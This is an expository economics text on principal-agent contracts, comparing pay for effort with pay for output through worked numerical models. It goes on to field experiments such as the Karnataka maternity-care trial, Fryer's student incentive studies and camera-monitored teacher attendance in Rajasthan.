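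Let each unit of effort be worth v to the principal and raise the measure by p, where both average one but vary with circumstances. The agent learns p before choosing his effort. If his pay is a + b × measure, he supplies e = b·p, so he works hardest when the measure is easiest to raise. For a risk-neutral agent with an effort cost of e²/2, the best rate is

b = (1 + cov(v, p)) / (1 + var(p))

The covariance cov(v, p) is positive if the measure is easy to raise when effort is valuable, and negative if it is easy to raise when effort has little value.

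Suppose v and p are each 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The left half of the table shows what the principal gets if she can use only the measure. The right half shows what she gets if she can also observe effort. In that case she pays 1 for each unit of effort, plus a second rate on the amount by which the measure exceeds its average for that level of effort.

| How the measure behaves | Best rate on the measure alone | Surplus | Second rate if she also sees effort | Surplus |
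|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to raise when effort is valuable | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Unrelated to the value of effort | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easy to raise when effort is wasted | 0.6 | 0.225 | −1 | 0.625 |

An agent without private knowledge would supply one unit of effort at a rate of 1 in all three cases, for a surplus of 0.5. The agent's knowledge adds 0.125 to that surplus when the measure tracks the real value of his work, and costs the principal up to 0.275 when it doesn't. A salesperson who can tell when a doctor is ready to reconsider a prescription is an asset if the firm pays for profit. If the firm pays for orders, he will earn bonuses by visiting pharmacies he knows are about to restock anyway.

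Even when the measure is easiest to raise when effort adds least to value, the best rate on the measure alone is positive, because the principal still wants some effort on average. Autor repeats an example of Baker's in which a unit of effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure in one state, and 5 to value and 10 to the measure in the other. The best rate is 0.8, even though the two effects are perfectly negatively correlated.

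The right half of the table also shows that adding an input measure lets the principal do as well as if the output measure were perfect. Because she can pay for effort directly, she no longer needs the output measure to get the agent to work, and can use it just to influence when he works. In the bottom row, she deducts pay when the output measure is higher than expected, so he works harder when the measure is hard to raise, which is when his effort is valuable.

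### When the agent knows how good he is

In all these models the agent learns something after he signs the contract. If he already knows how able he is before signing, the principal faces a different problem. Any contract that an average worker would accept may be more generous than she needs to offer an able worker, and the able worker has no reason to tell her that he would accept less.

Economists call the good worker's gain an information rent. Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, found that whether the principal should measure effort or output depends mainly on who keeps the output. Measuring effort is better for her if she keeps it, and measuring output is better if the agent keeps it and pays her a fee.

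An example shows where the rents come from. Let output be ability plus effort. Ability is 1 for a weak worker and 1.5 for a strong one, effort e costs either of them e²/2, and neither has a better job to go to. For both workers, one unit of effort maximizes output minus the cost of effort. The weak worker then produces 2 units at an effort cost of 0.5.

If the firm keeps the output and can measure effort, it pays 0.5 for one unit of effort. That unit also costs the strong worker 0.5, so he gains nothing. If the firm can measure only output, it pays 0.5 for an output of 2. The strong worker can produce that with half a unit of effort, which costs him 0.125, so he gains 0.375.

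If instead the worker keeps the output and owes the firm a fee, the weak worker can afford to pay at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose the firm sets this fee and can check only that the worker supplied one unit of effort. A strong worker then keeps 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the firm can check output instead, he has to stop at 2 units of output to qualify for that fee, and he keeps only 0.375.

| | Firm measures effort | Firm measures output |
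|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the output | 0 | 0.375 |
| Worker keeps the output | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The numbers are the strong worker's rents before the firm adjusts the contract to reduce them. A firm that measures output would reduce them, as in Sappington's example, by asking for less output than is efficient. If half the workers are strong, the firm does best to ask weak workers for half a unit of effort, which cuts the strong worker's rent to 0.125 but loses 0.125 of surplus on each weak worker.

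Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Input versus output incentive schemes*, had earlier compared measuring input with measuring output for agents who keep the result. They too favoured measuring output, arguing that able agents work harder when the contract doesn't distort the return on extra effort.

A principal who pays for output can also reduce rents by controlling other inputs. Goodhue (1998), in *Input Control and Common Risk*, studies American chicken farming, in which processing companies supply farmers with chicks and feed and don't let them choose how much to use. Suppose a weak farmer needs one unit of feed and one of effort to produce a flock, and each unit costs 1. A strong farmer is 25% more productive with any mix and could raise the same flock with 0.8 of each. If farmers buy their own feed and the company pays 2 per flock, the strong farmer spends 1.6 and gains 0.4. (For simplicity,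 output here is proportional to the square root of feed times effort.)

If the company instead supplies one unit of feed and pays 1 for the effort, the strong farmer can save only on effort. He needs 0.64 units, so his rent falls to 0.36. If the company supplies 10% more feed than the cheapest mix requires, the weak farmer's flock costs 0.009 more to produce, but the strong farmer's rent falls by another 0.033. Goodhue proves that such a company always gains by assigning the inputs. Others have explained the practice as a historical accident, a way to encourage innovation in feed and chicks, or a way to shift price risk away from farmers. These explanations could all be partly right.

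The zero in the table, which makes effort pay look so good, depends on both workers having the same alternatives. A strong worker can usually find a better job, and a firm that pays everyone the same for their hours may lose him.

Suppose a repair company pays windshield installers $120 a day. A fast installer fits six a day and could earn $130 elsewhere, and a slow one fits three and could earn $100. The company keeps the slow installer, loses the fast one and pays $40 per windshield. If it switches to $25 per windshield, the fast installer can earn $150 and stays, while the slow one would earn $75 and leaves. The company now pays $15 less per windshield without having to find out who was fast. It still pays the fast installer a rent, because just under $22 per windshield would have been enough to keep that installer.

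*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000) studies the Safelite Glass Corporation's switch from hourly wages to piece rates for its installers. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits also rose. ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing* reproduces Lazear's summary of the findings, which cover about 3,000 workers over 19 months. About half of the gain, roughly 22 percentage points, came from the average worker producing more. Some of the rest came from hiring more productive workers, and possibly from fewer of the best ones quitting.

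A firm that expected to gain little from piece rates would probably not have switched, so 44% likely overstates what an average firm would gain. Installing windshields also suits output pay unusually well, because a firm can easily count the windshields and knows who installed each one.

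## Observing actions, commitment and judging after the result

Safelite could pay its installers per windshield without forming an opinion of them, because it set the rate before they started work. Promotions, renewed contracts and good references usually aren't promised in advance. Someone decides on them later, based on what she knows by then.

An extra signal can never hurt a principal who can commit to ignoring it. Without that commitment, she will use what she sees, and the agent will change his behaviour because he knows this. Information she would want once the work is finished can therefore make the work worse.

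### Working for a reputation

Economists call an agent's wish to look able to future employers career concerns. Holmström built the first model of them, and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, extended it to compare different kinds of information. In the simplest version,

performance = talent + effort + noise

Nobody knows the agent's talent, including the agent. His employer pays him a fixed wage this year, and next year employers pay him whatever they believe his talent is worth. He therefore works this year only to raise that belief. Employers know this, so when they judge his talent from his output, they subtract the effort they expect, and on average he doesn't fool them. He works anyway, because if he slacked he would look less talented than he is.

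If talent and noise are normally distributed, one more unit of performance raises next year's wage by

variance of talent / (variance of talent + variance of noise)

and the agent works until one more unit of effort would cost him this much (ignoring the delay before he gets the money). With both variances equal to 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, he supplies 0.5 units of effort, against a first best of 1.

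Suppose employers can also see an index of industry sales that removes three quarters of the noise in his performance. His effort rises to 0.8, because performance is now better evidence of talent. If they instead see the result of an aptitude test that measures his talent with an error variance of 1, they rely less on his performance, and his effort falls to 0.33. The same test would help in a bonus contract with a risk-averse agent, because talent there is another source of variation that he can't control.

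More generally, an extra signal strengthens incentives if working harder moves it in the direction employers associate with talent, given what else they can see, and weakens them if working harder moves it the other way. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a worker whose employer sees only the condition of his machine. Heavy use wears the machine out, so he uses it less in order to look like a careful operator.

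Even performance data can be too detailed to motivate effort. Suppose a student's grade is talent plus effort. Her talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and her effort is either 0 or 1, where an effort of 1 costs her 0.5. If employers see the exact grade and expect her to slack, working helps her only if her talent is 0, because they then take her talent to be 1. That gain is worth 1/3 on average, less than the 0.5 that effort costs, so she slacks. If employers instead see only whether she passed, which takes a grade of at least 1, and expect everyone to work, a pass is worth 2, the average talent, and a fail is worth 0. A student who slacks fails one time in three, which lowers her average value by 2/3, more than the 0.5 she saves, so she works.

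The drawback is that everyone passes, so employers learn nothing about talent. The example also depends on the gap between 1 and 5. When talent and noise follow well-behaved distributions such as the bell curve, exact grades lead to more effort.

### Seeing the choice or only its consequences

In these models the agent works too little. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, instead studies an expert who doesn't have to exert effort, only to use what he knows. Prat finds that observing what the expert did can do harm when observing the result doesn't.

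Prat's own example is an investment adviser who each year puts a client's money into either a technology company or a utility. Each is the better choice half the time. Half of all advisers are able. An able adviser's hunch is always right when technology is the better choice, but right only half the time when the utility is better. A weak adviser's hunch is right half the time in both cases. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and each wants the client to think him able.

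An adviser who follows his hunch is right 5/8 of the time, so the client wants him to follow it. Suppose she expects him to do so, and sees both his pick and which company did better. The table shows the probability she then assigns to the adviser being able.

| | Technology did better | The utility did better |
|---|---|---|
| He picked technology | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He picked the utility | 0 | 1/2 |

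The zero is there because an able adviser never misses a good technology year. Suppose the adviser's hunch favours the utility, which then has a 2/3 chance of doing better. If he follows the hunch, his reputation will average 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.33. If he picks technology, it will average 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.56. So he picks technology, although he thinks it is probably the wrong choice. Prat proves that this example has no equilibrium in which the client learns anything from the pick. If all advisers pick technology every year, they are right only half the time, and she can't tell the able ones from the weak ones.

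If the client sees only whether the adviser was right, her belief that he is able rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat gives 2/5 after a failure, but the example's numbers imply 1/3, and the conclusion is the same.) He can look good only by being right, so he follows his hunch. She gets the better choice 5/8 of the time and learns something about his ability.

Seeing the picks isn't always harmful. If an able adviser can also recognise a good utility year at least 75% of the time, choosing the utility is no longer such a bad sign, and he follows his hunch even when the client is watching. She can then judge his ability better than she could from results alone. Seeing the picks does harm when one choice makes him look much smarter than the other. The client also learns most from seeing the pick in those cases, so she is most tempted to look when she should have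 promised not to.

She could promise to look at his pick only sometimes. In the original example, if she always sees the result, he still follows his hunch as long as she sees his pick no more than 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. If she sees the result only half the time, the limit falls to 2/13, or about 15%, because he is less likely to be caught picking the wrong company. Prat shows in general that a principal who sees more of the consequences can see more of the actions without leading the agent to ignore his own information. This implies that she shouldn't see an action before its consequences are known.

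Prat finds this pattern in freedom-of-information laws. More than 30 countries have adopted open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Prat also cites evidence that American pension funds earned less than mutual funds. Pension fund investors talk to their managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but it is weak support because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

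Seeing consequences can also backfire when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. Suppose an inspector thinks a bridge is 70% likely to be safe. If the public will eventually find out whether he was right, passing the bridge is best for his reputation. But the public would much rather he closed it, because wrongly closing a bridge does far less harm than a collapse.

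In Prat's model, the adviser receives his information without effort, but most experts have to work for theirs. According to *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (2012), agents favour particular kinds of projects when their choices are observed. They work harder to inform themselves if the success of those projects depends mainly on how well informed they are, and less hard if information makes little difference.

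### Threats and promises that don't last

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer 1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken the agent's incentives by making it harder for the principal to commit to a threat.

Suppose that half of all salespeople are able, and that a salesperson doesn't know whether he is. He meets his target if he is able and prepares, and misses it otherwise. Preparing costs him $200, and keeping his job is worth $1,000 to him. If his manager sees only whether he met the target, she dismisses him for missing it, because she assumes that he prepared and concludes that he isn't able. Preparing then gives him a 50% chance of keeping his job, which is worth $500, so he prepares.

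Now suppose she can easily find out why he missed it. If he is able but coasted, she would rather keep him than hire a stranger who has only a 50% chance of being able. An able salesperson therefore keeps his job even if he coasts, and one who isn't able loses it even if he prepares, so neither has a reason to prepare. She would be better off not knowing why he missed it. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he knows.

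Promises of risky pay have a similar weakness if results take time to arrive. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies contracts that the two sides can rewrite after the agent has acted but before anyone sees the result. By then the risk in the agent's pay can no longer affect his effort, and both sides would gain by removing it.

The salesperson in the earlier example has an 80% chance of a $2,000 order if he prepares and 40% if he coasts. He needs a guaranteed $1,000 for a week in which he prepares, or $800 for one in which he coasts. Now assume he is risk-averse and values money by its logarithm, so that losing a tenth of his pay hurts equally at any level. If the manager can commit, the cheapest contract that gets him to prepare pays $1,118 after an order and $640 otherwise. It costs her $1,022 on average, including a $22 risk premium,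 and leaves the firm $578.

But suppose the orders arrive weeks after the visits. Once the visits are over, she could replace the risky pay with a guaranteed $1,000. He would be just as happy, and she would save $22. If he expects this, though, he will not prepare, since he will collect the $1,000 anyway. So no contract can make him certain to prepare.

At best, she can get him to prepare most of the time. She can't tell a prepared visit from a lazy one, so any safer deal she offers to those who prepared will also attract those who coasted, unless she pays the coasters more. In this example, each extra dollar of certain pay for someone who coasted lets her reduce the risk for someone who prepared and save about 24 cents. Rewriting the contract is therefore not worthwhile if at least 24 salespeople coast for every 100 who prepare. The formula in the working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole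 (1988), gives about 81% as the highest possible chance that he prepares. The firm's average profit falls from $578 to $466.

This can happen without anyone choosing at random, as long as some salespeople find preparing slightly more trouble than others do and the manager can't tell which. After the visits, she lets each choose between a certain $800 and the risky pay, and those who coasted take the $800. Fudenberg and Tirole thought executive pay looked a little like this, since many American executives could swap a bonus they had already earned for stock options. They describe this as a casual impression and did not test it.

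Whether renegotiation weakens incentives depends on who proposes the new contract. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, explains that if only the agent can make an offer, he can still be relied on to work hard, as Ma and Matthews had shown. Asking for safer pay would suggest that he hadn't worked hard, so an agent who did work hard doesn't ask. But Wickelgren shows that if the principal can make even one offer, in any round, the incentive problem returns in full. The problem gets worse if nobody knows when the result will arrive, because each choice of pay reveals information and invites another round of renegotiation.

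A principal can also judge work halfway through. Chen and Chiu (2011), in *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design*, study a two-stage project in which a good start makes later effort more productive. Suppose half of all projects start well. Second-stage effort costs the agent $200 and raises the chance of final success from 40% to 80% after a good start, but only from 10% to 30% after a bad one. If he doesn't know how the first stage went, effort adds 30 percentage points on average, so a $667 bonus for final success is enough to make him work. If he knows, he needs only $500 after a good start but $1,000 after a bad one.

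The larger bonus after a bad start also rewards him for starting badly. Without the review, his expected bonus is $333 higher after a good start than after a bad one, but only $100 higher with it. The principal may then have to raise the bonus after a good start to get any effort in the first stage. Chen and Chiu find that a review can still be worthwhile when the encouragement from good news outweighs the discouragement from bad news. A review is more clearly useful when the principal would change her plans after a bad report, for example by stopping the project.

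### How people judge once they know the result

The principals in these models interpret what they see correctly, but people judging a decision afterwards tend to give too much weight to its outcome, which psychologists call outcome bias.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and how they turned out. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The operation succeeded in some versions of the story, and the patient died in others. The students knew that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of the decision's quality. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision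 maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants, and each rated both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one kind of outcome, and found the bias again.

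People might be more careful when they are responsible for someone's pay than when they rate a stranger in a story and nothing is at stake. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, tested this in an experiment with principals and agents. The principals could see exactly how much effort each agent had made, so they could learn only about the agent's luck from the result. Luck still affected their judgements of the agents, and this weakened the agents' incentives to work.

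Suppose a manager can see whether a salesperson prepared and pays him $300 more if he did. Preparing costs him $200, so he prepares. If she pays the $300 for an order instead, he doesn't prepare, because preparing raises his chance of getting the order by only 40 percentage points, which is worth $120 to him. If she splits the $300 between preparation and the order, he stops preparing once more than about 56% of it depends on the order. Tying his pay to the order also makes him bear risk, which serves no purpose because she can see whether he prepared.

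Brownback and Kuhn tested two remedies for this bias, and neither worked. The first was to let either the principal or the agent control whether the principal learned about luck. Principals didn't avoid the information, and agents used their control to reduce their own punishments. The second was to have an independent third party judge the agent, but third parties were biased too.

In these experiments the judge knows everything relevant, which rarely happens at work. When the judge can't see effort, the informativeness principle implies that results should count, so people who have learned to take bad results as a sign of bad work may be using a sensible habit where it doesn't apply. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study of professional basketball coaches, is harder to explain this way. Coaches changed their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the game was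 so close that the result gave almost no information about the team. They did so even when they had expected to lose, or had lost because of things outside the team's control.

Outcome bias can also lead agents to make worse choices. A model by Loewenfeld predicts that a biased principal may reward the worse of two options if it usually turns out better. For example, an agent might choose between two bets on the roll of a die. Bet B pays the number rolled, in dollars. Bet A pays $6.50 on a one and 50 cents less than B on any other roll. A pays $4 on average and B pays $3.50, and A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more. But B pays more on five rolls out of six. A principal who compares the two after the roll will usually conclude that choosing A was a mistake, so an agent who wants to please her chooses B.

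Judging before the result would remove this temptation, because luck would not yet have affected the outcome. But the judge would then have only her own idea of what will work, and the agent could do well by guessing it. Prat describes a model of Prendergast's in which the principal has some information of her own and the agent has some idea of what it is. If his pay depends on how closely his report agrees with her information, he shifts the report towards what he thinks she believes. Paying him the same whatever he reports would make him honest, but he would then make as little effort as possible to find anything out.

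Judging by results avoids this, but it can take a long time. In Prat's example, an able adviser who follows his hunches is right 75% of the time, and a weak one 50%. Over eight years, an able adviser will typically be right six times. A client who initially gave the adviser an even chance of being able would then be only 74% sure of his ability.

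## Field experiments that compared pay for inputs with pay for outputs

Judging work by its results can take years, and paying for actions only helps if someone knows which actions to pay for. It is hard to learn how much each problem matters by comparing firms' contracts, because firms that pay for output usually differ in other ways from firms that pay for hours. It is fairer to randomly assign similar agents to be paid for either inputs or outputs. Few researchers have run such an experiment, because they need to measure both the work and its results well enough to base pay on either.

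In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) ran a trial comparing pay for inputs with pay for outputs among maternity-care providers, mostly doctors, in rural Karnataka, southern India. As far as they knew, it was the first such trial in health care.

### Two contracts for delivering babies

Nearly all births in Karnataka take place in medical facilities, but in 2013 144 mothers still died there for every 100,000 live births. The trial covered private providers who delivered at least two babies a month. Of the 140 who signed up, 38 stayed to the end with an input contract, 53 with an output contract and 44 in a control group without incentive pay. All three groups got the same treatment guidelines, the same visits from researchers and 2,500 rupees (about $45) per visit for their time, so any difference between them should come from the incentive pay.

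The input contract paid providers for following World Health Organization guidelines in five areas, from care during pregnancy to advice on looking after the newborn. In childbirth care, for example, patients had been getting about 65% of the recommended steps, and a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above that.

The output contract covered four bad outcomes: heavy bleeding after birth, infection (sepsis), pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), and the death of a newborn. A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point by which the share of patients with heavy bleeding fell below 35%, with similar terms for infection and pre-eclampsia, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. Both contracts paid out once, at the end. A provider could earn at most about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15% of a specialist's yearly salary, and could not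 lose money.

The researchers relied on interviews with mothers because providers would have had good reason to make their own records look better. They interviewed 2,895 women, usually within three weeks of the birth. Before the trial, nurses had recorded what happened in 150 deliveries, and the researchers had used these records to check which questions mothers could answer reliably. Providers didn't know the exact questions. They knew that sending risky patients elsewhere would void the contract, and the researchers surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to check whether any had done so.

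### Similar results at very different cost

In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had heavy bleeding. Mohanan and colleagues found that both contracts cut this by about a fifth.

| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Change in heavy bleeding | −8.4 points (−23%) | −7.4 points (−20%) |
| Average payment per provider | 13,850 rupees ($252) | 56,812 rupees ($1,033) |
| Payment per point of improvement | about 1,650 rupees | about 7,700 rupees |

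Both reductions remain statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Neither contract measurably changed the other three outcomes. Providers can do little about pre-eclampsia, and 99% of the control group already wore gloves, the main precaution against infection.

An improvement under the output contract therefore cost more than four times as much. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect a risk premium, but the contract's terms could explain it more simply. In the control group, 1.2% of newborns died. At that rate, with about 21 mothers surveyed per provider, more than three in four providers would have had no deaths and collected the 15,000 rupees without changing anything. This clause alone would cost about 11,600 rupees per provider, over 80% of the average input payment.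 Luck would also have earned providers money for bleeding, because one whose true rate stayed at 36.5% would sometimes be paid after a run of good cases but would never owe anything after a bad run. With 21 patients, this is worth about 3,000 rupees on average. These payments resemble the rents that arise when pay has a floor.

The trial can't measure a risk premium, because the researchers set the rates to fit their budget and didn't look for the lowest pay that providers would accept. More risk-averse providers also didn't respond differently to either contract. This isn't evidence against the theory, because in the linear model risk aversion affects the pay an agent demands, not how hard he works at a given rate. One result hints that uncertainty may make output pay less effective for some providers. J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary from a research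 network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that output pay cut bleeding by 13 percentage points among emotionally stable providers and had no effect on anxious ones. But this result comes from splitting up a group of 53.

The input contract may also have cost less because providers hardly improved on most of what it measured. The researchers tracked 48 indicators of care, and none of the five areas showed a significant gain under input pay. Bleeding probably fell because of a few changes that barely affect a broad average. Clinics with either contract were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding, though 93% of the control clinics already had them. Under output pay, providers also had to remove the placenta by hand less often, a sign that fewer births had gone wrong. These estimates are only weakly significant, and the researchers hadn't planned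 this part of the analysis in advance. The evidence that both contracts worked is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how they worked.

Changes in who came to the clinics don't explain the gains, because providers with incentive pay saw, if anything, riskier patients. Based on the mothers' characteristics, 52% of patients in the input group and 55% in the output group were expected to have at least one of the four bad outcomes, compared with 46% in the control group. Mohanan and colleagues think better care may have attracted women who expected complications, in which case the true improvements were larger than the measured ones.

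### Did skilled providers do better under output pay?

About 59% of the providers had specialist training in obstetrics or a related field. Raith's work on specific knowledge suggests that output pay should suit people who know things the principal doesn't, but in Mohanan and colleagues' model, less trained providers hold mistaken beliefs about which treatments work. Those beliefs don't matter under input pay, because providers earn money for following the guidelines whatever they believe, but under output pay providers act on them.

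Mistaken beliefs about which weeks are good can reduce the surplus by more than correct beliefs raise it. In the simplified version of Raith's model, leaving aside noise and risk, output pay raises the surplus from 0.5 to 0.625 if the agent can tell good weeks from poor ones. An agent who confuses the two works hardest in the poor weeks, and the surplus falls to 0.125. In this example, output pay is better only if at least three in four agents can tell which weeks are which.

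The 2019 working paper reported that specialists "performed better" under output pay. The published abstract says they "may have performed better", and that caution is justified. The table shows the change in heavy bleeding relative to control-group providers with the same training.

| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Providers without specialist training | −5.2 points | −0.7 points |
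| Specialists | −10.6 points | −10.1 points |
| Gap between them | 5.4 points | 9.4 points |

The 9.4-point gap between specialists and the less trained under output pay is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant even at that level once the analysis accounts for specialists' better-equipped clinics. The gap under input pay isn't significant, which is why the working paper describes the two groups as performing equally under that contract. But the two gaps differ by only 4 points, and each has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of its chance error) of more than 5, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Specialists also did no better under output pay than under input pay. If there is a real pattern, it is that output pay did little for the less trained.

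Some evidence suggests that specialists used their freedom. Output pay raised the share who said they had tried a new way of delivering care by 36 percentage points, while the 14-point rise under input pay could easily be due to chance. However, providers reported this themselves, and what they did about bleeding looks much the same under both contracts.

Heavy bleeding may be a poor test of specific knowledge. The guidelines recommend the same drug for every mother, so a list of steps works well and a skilled doctor's judgement adds little. Difficult cases that call for judgement would be a better test, but a sample this size contains few of them.

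A fixed list can also go out of date. Providers with input contracts became about 7 percentage points more likely to massage the mother's abdomen after delivery, which India's guidelines recommended at the time. The World Health Organization has since dropped it from standard practice. Providers with output contracts, who weren't paid to follow the list, didn't do it more often.

### When the agent doesn't know how to get results

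Doctors without specialist training still know roughly how to deliver a baby, whereas a nine-year-old may have no idea how to get a better mark in maths.

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) describes experiments in 203 American schools with about 27,000 pupils. Roughly half the schools, chosen at random within each city, paid their pupils. In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short computer quiz on it. In New York, fourth and seventh graders earned money for their scores on ten tests during the year. In Chicago, ninth graders earned up to $50 for each good grade in five courses, but received half of the money only when they graduated from high school.

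The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on each city's main achievement test, for which nobody was paid. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Paid for | Average earned | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, grade 2 | Books read | $14 | +0.01 (0.07) | +0.08 (0.09) |
| New York, grade 4 | Test scores | $139 | −0.03 (0.03) | +0.06 (0.05) |
| New York, grade 7 | Test scores | $232 | 0.00 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.04) |
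| Chicago, grade 9 | Course grades | $696 | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.01 (0.02) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. Fryer designed the experiments to detect gains of 0.15 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. The payments were cheap enough that much smaller gains would have been worth the money.

The payments also did little to improve the results they rewarded. By the end of the year, paid seventh graders in New York scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than unpaid pupils on the maths tests used to set the payments. In Chicago, grades rose slightly and pupils passed about half a course more, but both effects are marginally significant.

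The pupils were enthusiastic about the paid tests. Researchers in New York followed 12 pupils and their families and observed ten classrooms. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new rule, they voted almost unanimously to take the tests every day. But when the researchers asked pupils how they could earn more next time, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

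On this account, output pay failed because the pupils didn't know which inputs raise scores, whereas input pay in Dallas only required a child to know how to read a book. Models of specific knowledge assume the opposite, that the agent knows best what will work.

In a 2010 working paper, Fryer concluded from these results and those of a fourth city, Washington, that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. Middle-school pupils in Washington earned up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other measures that varied by school, such as completed homework (Institute of Education Sciences, 2010). Reading scores there rose by about 0.15 standard deviations and maths scores by 0.11, though only the reading gain was even marginally significant.

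Fryer is more cautious in the published article because the Dallas results were mixed. Pupils who took the English-language test gained 0.17 standard deviations in reading, which is statistically significant. Those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, lost 0.12, which could be due to chance. Fryer suspects that reading in English may have set back the weakest Spanish readers, but has no direct test of this. The evidence for input pay in these experiments therefore comes largely from the Dallas pupils who took the English test.

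The cities also differed in many ways besides what they paid for, which makes them hard to compare. The Dallas pupils were the youngest, and they had more control over whether they got paid. Fryer lists other reasons why paying for books might work better. Children may find it hard to work towards a payment weeks away. Pupils found some of the New York tests arbitrary, so risk-averse children might reasonably not bother. Good scores may also depend on things pupils don't control, such as good teaching. The size of the payments is a less likely reason. A pupil who improved by a quarter of a standard deviation would have earned about $14 more in Dallas or in fourth grade in New York, and over $30 more in the older grades in New York and Chicago.

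Fryer's experiments compare each kind of pay with no pay, so they show only indirectly how paying for inputs compares with paying for outputs. A trial that randomly assigned children in the same schools to be paid for either reading books or test scores could compare the two more directly.

### The tasks that lost out

Both kinds of contract can draw effort away from other work, and these trials contain an example of each.

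In Karnataka, the researchers included newborn deaths in the output contract partly to stop providers from neglecting newborns, but providers on output pay still gave mothers significantly less advice on newborn care. There was no such drop under input pay, which rewarded that advice directly. Before the trial, about 35% of providers had rated newborn deaths the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and they generally attributed these deaths to what families did at home. A provider who believes his advice won't change the result has no financial reason to give it, however large the bonus. Newborn deaths didn't measurably rise, but they were too rare for the trial to detect a small change.

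*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) reports an experiment with pay for inputs among fifth graders in 50 Houston schools. In half of the schools, pupils earned $2 for each maths skill they mastered in a practice programme and confirmed in a computer test. They mastered about one standard deviation more skills than pupils in the other schools. Their maths scores on the state exam rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but their reading scores, for which they were not paid, fell by 0.08.

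The equal-compensation principle predicts this when one task pays and another doesn't. In Washington, where pupils could earn money for several things at once, Fryer and colleagues found gains in both subjects.

The effects also varied with pupils' starting scores. Pupils who started with high scores gained 0.23 standard deviations in maths and lost nothing in reading. Pupils who started with low scores also did more maths exercises, but their maths scores didn't improve and their reading scores fell by 0.17 standard deviations. A year after the payments stopped, these low-scoring pupils were behind similar pupils in the unpaid schools by 0.22 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in reading.

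Fryer and colleagues explain this with a model in which pupils don't know their own ability. A child who works harder than ever because of the incentives and still does badly concludes that he is no good at the subject and stops trying. They think a loss of interest in learning is a less likely cause, because pupils' reported motivation barely changed. Neither explanation comes from the basic multitask model, in which removing a bonus simply ends its effects.

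The Houston experiment also paid parents $2 per skill and teachers up to $10,100 for their pupils' test scores, so it wasn't a pure test of input pay. Some of the shift away from reading may have come from the adults.

### Paying for attendance

Input pay works best when a single action is easy to verify and nearly everything else follows from it. A teacher's attendance in a village with only one teacher comes close to meeting this condition.

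Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs small village schools that close whenever their teacher is away. In August 2003 teachers were absent 44% of the time. The charity then gave the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools a camera, and a pupil took a time-stamped photo of the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the photos were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the 56 other schools kept a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

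Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied teachers in rural India who were paid according to their attendance, which was recorded with cameras. On unannounced visits over 30 months, researchers found 21% of these teachers absent, against 42% of teachers in the comparison group. Pupils of the teachers with cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. After two and a half years, they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a regular primary school, which required passing a test.

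When the schools were open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as the others, even though they could have posed for the photographs and done little in between. Their pupils therefore got more lessons. Duflo and colleagues infer that teaching takes little extra effort for a teacher who is already in the classroom. The prizes for exam results in Kenya, by contrast, had not changed teachers' attendance.

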